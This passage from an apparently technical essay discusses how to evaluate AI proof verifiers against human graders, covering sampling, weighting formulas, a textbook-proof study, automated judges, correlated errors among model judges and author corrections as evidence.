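The other references can help with parts of such a study, but none of them removes the need for human judgement:

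| Reference | If it marks an item sound | If it marks an item faulty | Main blind spot | Where human judgement returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The graders found no error | The graders reported an error, which others can check | Errors the graders overlook | In every verdict |
| Lean | The formal theorem is true | The formal proof fails, though the prose may be sound | Differences between the prose and the Lean code | Deciding whether the two match |
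| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | The program fails a test, and is wrong if the test is valid | Untested inputs | Deciding what the program should do |
| Injected errors | Nobody has found an error in the original | The item contains a known error, if the edit worked | Natural errors unlike the injected ones | Choosing the errors and checking the originals |
| Adjudication | The expert found no error, or rejected the reported one | The expert confirmed an error | Errors the expert misses or never gets to see | In every ruling |

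### Setting up the comparison

The researchers should first set a labelling convention that specifies whether a true but unjustified step is an error, which step to mark when a proof omits a case, and which theorems a solution may cite without proof. They should give the verifier, the graders and the adjudicators the same rules. Otherwise, a difference in strictness could look like a difference in ability.

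Next, the researchers should fix the verifier's model version, its prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining their results before anyone labels an item. A researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts will overstate the verifier's accuracy. The test items should be a random sample of the kind of work the claim is about, including contested items.

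The graders then judge the same items without help from a language model. The study should state their expertise, their time limit and whether they saw reference solutions, because a verifier that beats a student with 20 minutes may not beat a specialist with a day. The verifier should get the same materials as the graders. An additional grader who follows the same procedure as the verifier would provide a matched human baseline.

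The adjudicators should receive the disagreements and the sampled agreements in one shuffled set. Checking only what a verifier flags would measure its precision but not its sensitivity. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), for example, experts reviewed 316 mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 reported in published AI papers, and confirmed 263 (83%).

The adjudicators could read each item twice, first with only the solution and then with any objections. The researchers should decide in advance which reading counts. They could rewrite the objections in one style to hide their source. They could also add the deliberately false objections described earlier to some items on which the verifier and graders agreed, so that adjudicators can't guess which items were disagreements.

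The second reading could make a large difference. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-120b rated an invalid solution as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions. When it judged specific reported errors, the corresponding figure was 90%. People may not benefit to the same degree.

### Weighting the results

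Suppose the verifier and the graders judge 1,000 proofs and agree on 870. The adjudicators check all 130 disagreements and a random 200 of the agreements. They side with the verifier on 90 disagreements and with the graders on 35, and leave five undecided. They also find that the verifier and the graders were both wrong on four of the 200 agreements.

The verifier was right on 286 of the 330 checked items, or 87%. This understates its accuracy, because disagreements make up 39% of the checked items but only 13% of all the proofs. A corrected estimate has to count each checked agreement 870 / 200 = 4.35 times and each disagreement once.

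Let N be the number of items, A the number of agreements, n the number of agreements checked and e the number of those found to be wrong. Let V and G be the numbers of disagreements decided for the verifier and the graders. Then:

verifier's accuracy = [A × (1 − e/n) + V] / N

graders' accuracy = [A × (1 − e/n) + G] / N

This gives 94.3% for the verifier and 88.8% for the graders, if the undecided items count as errors for both. The verifier's lead is (V − G) / N, or 5.5 points. It would be 5.0 points if the graders were right on all five undecided items, and 6.0 if the verifier was.

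Most of the uncertainty about the verifier's accuracy on these 1,000 proofs comes from the four errors found among the agreements. They imply about 17 shared errors in all, but the 95% interval runs from 6 to 40, so the verifier's accuracy could be from 92.0% to 95.4%. One more error in the sample would lower the verifier's and the graders' accuracy by 0.4 points each, while one more disagreement decided in the verifier's favor would raise its accuracy by 0.1 points.

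Sensitivity is even less certain. Suppose the verifier correctly flagged 270 faulty proofs and missed 20 that the graders caught, and that the shared errors are all faulty proofs that both the verifier and the graders passed. The verifier's sensitivity is then about 88%, but could be anywhere from 82% to 91%. It therefore makes sense to draw more of the sample from proofs that both passed than from proofs that both flagged, and to weight the two groups separately.

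The sample has to be random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* distinguishes a sampling interval from the limits that the labels alone impose. In this example, nobody checked 670 of the agreements. If all of them were wrong, the verifier's accuracy would be only 29%, but random selection makes this extremely unlikely.

The 5.5-point lead also has a sampling error if the claim extends to other proofs of the same kind. Its 95% interval is about 3.3 to 7.7 points if the 1,000 proofs are independent, but several solutions to the same problem are not independent. In Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, simple programs checked the final answers in groups of eight solutions to the same problem. The programs' errors were so clustered that each group provided only about as much information as 1.7 independent solutions. If the 1,000 proofs were eight solutions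 to each of 125 problems and the results clustered as strongly, the interval for the lead would widen to between 0.8 and 10.2 points. Researchers should therefore use many different problems and group the proofs by problem when computing the interval.

### A study of textbook proofs

Fang, Hua and colleagues used much of this design in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (October 2026). They had trained a model on proofs from university textbooks and needed to check the verifier that scored its solutions. The verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each solution eight times with access to the reference solution, and passed it only if no review found an error.

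The researchers froze the verifier and the sampling plan before they saw any human labels. They then chose 600 solutions, 100 from each of six subjects, with equal numbers in each of four groups defined by how many reviews had found no error. The annotators were mathematicians with doctorates or similar qualifications. They saw the problem, the reference solution and the numbered steps, but not the verifier's judgements or which model had written the solution.

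| Reviews finding no error | Verifier's verdict | Share of all solutions | Accepted by the annotators | Agreement with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | Pass | 42.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | Reject | 7.8% | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | Reject | 18.1% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| 0 of 8 | Reject | 31.8% | 2.8% | 97.2% |

The plain average of the four agreement rates is 74.5%. The study's weighted average is higher, at 85.9%, because solutions with exactly one objection were a quarter of the sample but only 8% of all solutions. The annotators rejected 8.7% of the solutions that the verifier had passed (95% interval 6.3% to 11.5%) and accepted 18.1% of those it had rejected (15.3% to 21.1%).

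The results suggest that a single objection is not enough reason to reject a solution. If the verifier had allowed one objection, its agreement with the annotators would have been about 89%. But the idea for this change came from the same labels, so a fair test of the new rule would need new labels.

A second annotator independently labelled 180 of the solutions (30%) and reached the same verdict as the first on 89.4% of them. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. A benchmark that requires the exact step would therefore often mark a qualified human wrong, so comparing the explanations would be fairer.

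This study can't show whether the verifier is better than the annotators, because it treats their final labels as the truth. In about 10 of every 100 solutions, the verifier reported an error and the annotators accepted the solution. In about four, the annotators reported an error and the verifier accepted the solution. A third annotator settled cases in which the first two disagreed or someone was unsure, but no one ruled on the verifier's objections. If the verifier was right in more than half of these 14 or so disagreements, it was more accurate than the labels used to score it.

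The verifier and the annotators may also share errors, particularly since both worked from the same reference solution. GPT-5.6 Luna had also helped select the problems by screening out those it judged incomplete or lacking a usable solution. A mathematician with a PhD reviewed all 300 remaining problems, but the review could not restore any suitable ones that the model had wrongly removed.

### How much labour can an automated auditor save?

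Replacing some of the adjudicators with a language model would make such a study cheaper, but people would first have to measure the model's error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calculated when this is worthwhile compared with having people check a random sample of the answers directly. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and answerer.

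The automated judge saved human labels in only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which uses images. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

A judge can be accurate but of little use here. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would be right 80.5% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A judge's usefulness depends on the gap between how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones, because a small gap magnifies every uncertainty in its measured error rates. Even the judge from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones,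 would need about 56% more human labels than direct checking when two-thirds of the answers are right.

These calculations favour the automated judge because they assume that it can give unlimited verdicts and that researchers can find right and wrong answers to calibrate it on without extra work. In the six successful pairs, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. An expert's ruling on a long proof costs far more than that, so for proofs the obstacle is more likely to be the judge's accuracy than its price.

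Models can also help by sorting items into groups before people sample from them. With 200 human labels, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points. Matching that error without grouping would take about 250 labels. Sampling the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups. Fang and colleagues' equal groups also make overall accuracy harder to estimate, but they give more information about the rare solutions with exactly one objection.

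### Combining references

References that make different mistakes can be used to correct each other. Suppose experts miss 20% of flaws and a second reference misses 30%. If they miss flaws independently, both miss only 6%. If the second reference misses every flaw the experts miss, adding it leaves the share missed at 20%.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) shows the value of a different kind of check. People wrote and reviewed formal versions of theorems from 50 papers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited them and found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Lean could not have caught the mistakes in the formal statements, and the human reviewers had overlooked them, but the reviewers could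 confirm the models' findings.

Pooling several models also helps. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. More systems of the same kind might not have found them.

Agreement between models is weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges:

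effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would produce less than one such case.

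Both studies count a judge as wrong when it contradicts the benchmark's label. If the label is wrong, judges that correctly contradict it will appear to share an error, as with 24 of the HaluEval answers described earlier. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among their ten weaker judges. But the three leading models contradicted only about 8% of the labels, so even a few wrong labels could explain much of the apparent overlap in their errors.

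The clearest example of a shared source is Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' work, where Claude models wrote the proofs and another Claude model audited the labels. The researchers place more weight on four outside benchmarks, three with human labels and one, PRMBench, with injected errors. The verifier trained on Lean labels beat the one trained on PRM800K on three of the four, including PRMBench, so its advantage doesn't depend on one model family's judgement or on one kind of reference.

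Statistical models that combine several imperfect references can't remove this problem. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that latent-class models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data well but give different estimates of sensitivity.

It may be better to give each reference a separate task. Lean can settle whether a disputed lemma is true if someone can state it faithfully in Lean, and planted flaws can test the adjudicators. In the 1,000-proof example, the researchers could add proofs with planted flaws to the agreements. If the adjudicators caught 80% of these flaws, the estimate of 17 shared errors would rise to about 22, assuming natural flaws were equally easy to find.

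### Can later use provide an independent test?

Having a verifier choose the best of several proofs seems a practical way to test it, because this measures what the verifier helps people achieve. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried this with 30 Olympiad problems, each with about 33 proofs. Human grades decided whether the chosen proof was correct, so the test is circular in the same way as a benchmark score. It would be more independent if the chosen proofs also had to pass Lean's check after being faithfully translated into Lean.

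Errors that authors later concede are better evidence, because authors have little reason to admit a mistake that isn't there. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, proposes possible errors in one stage and checks each of them in another. It found mistakes in every paper in a set of 11 OpenAI preprints. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived.

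The same source describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro wrote and then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, which come from the same company as GPT-6 Pro, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Benchmark authors have also conceded errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions whose authors corrected four answers during testing, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. It also reports that Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed 12 more after an AI-assisted review. These cases show that models can find errors that specialists missed in their own work, but they don't show how often the models are wrong.

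When a model's objection prompts an author's correction, the author may also have been persuaded by the objection. Collections of older corrections avoid this problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* searched for papers from 2023 to 2025 whose revision notes mentioned a flawed result, and checked by hand that each note identified a specific error. *K2-Horizon* likewise started from authors' own corrections, partly because deliberately inserted errors can be unnatural. But the notes and the corrected papers are public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

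Researchers could avoid both problems by running a frozen verifier on new preprints and keeping its reports sealed. Graders would check the same preprints within a set time. As authors corrected their papers over the following years, the researchers could count how many of the corrected errors the verifier and the graders had each found. This would compare their sensitivity to errors that somebody eventually noticed, without relying on the graders' labels. It would not measure false alarms, and by the time enough corrections had accumulated, the verifier would probably be obsolete.
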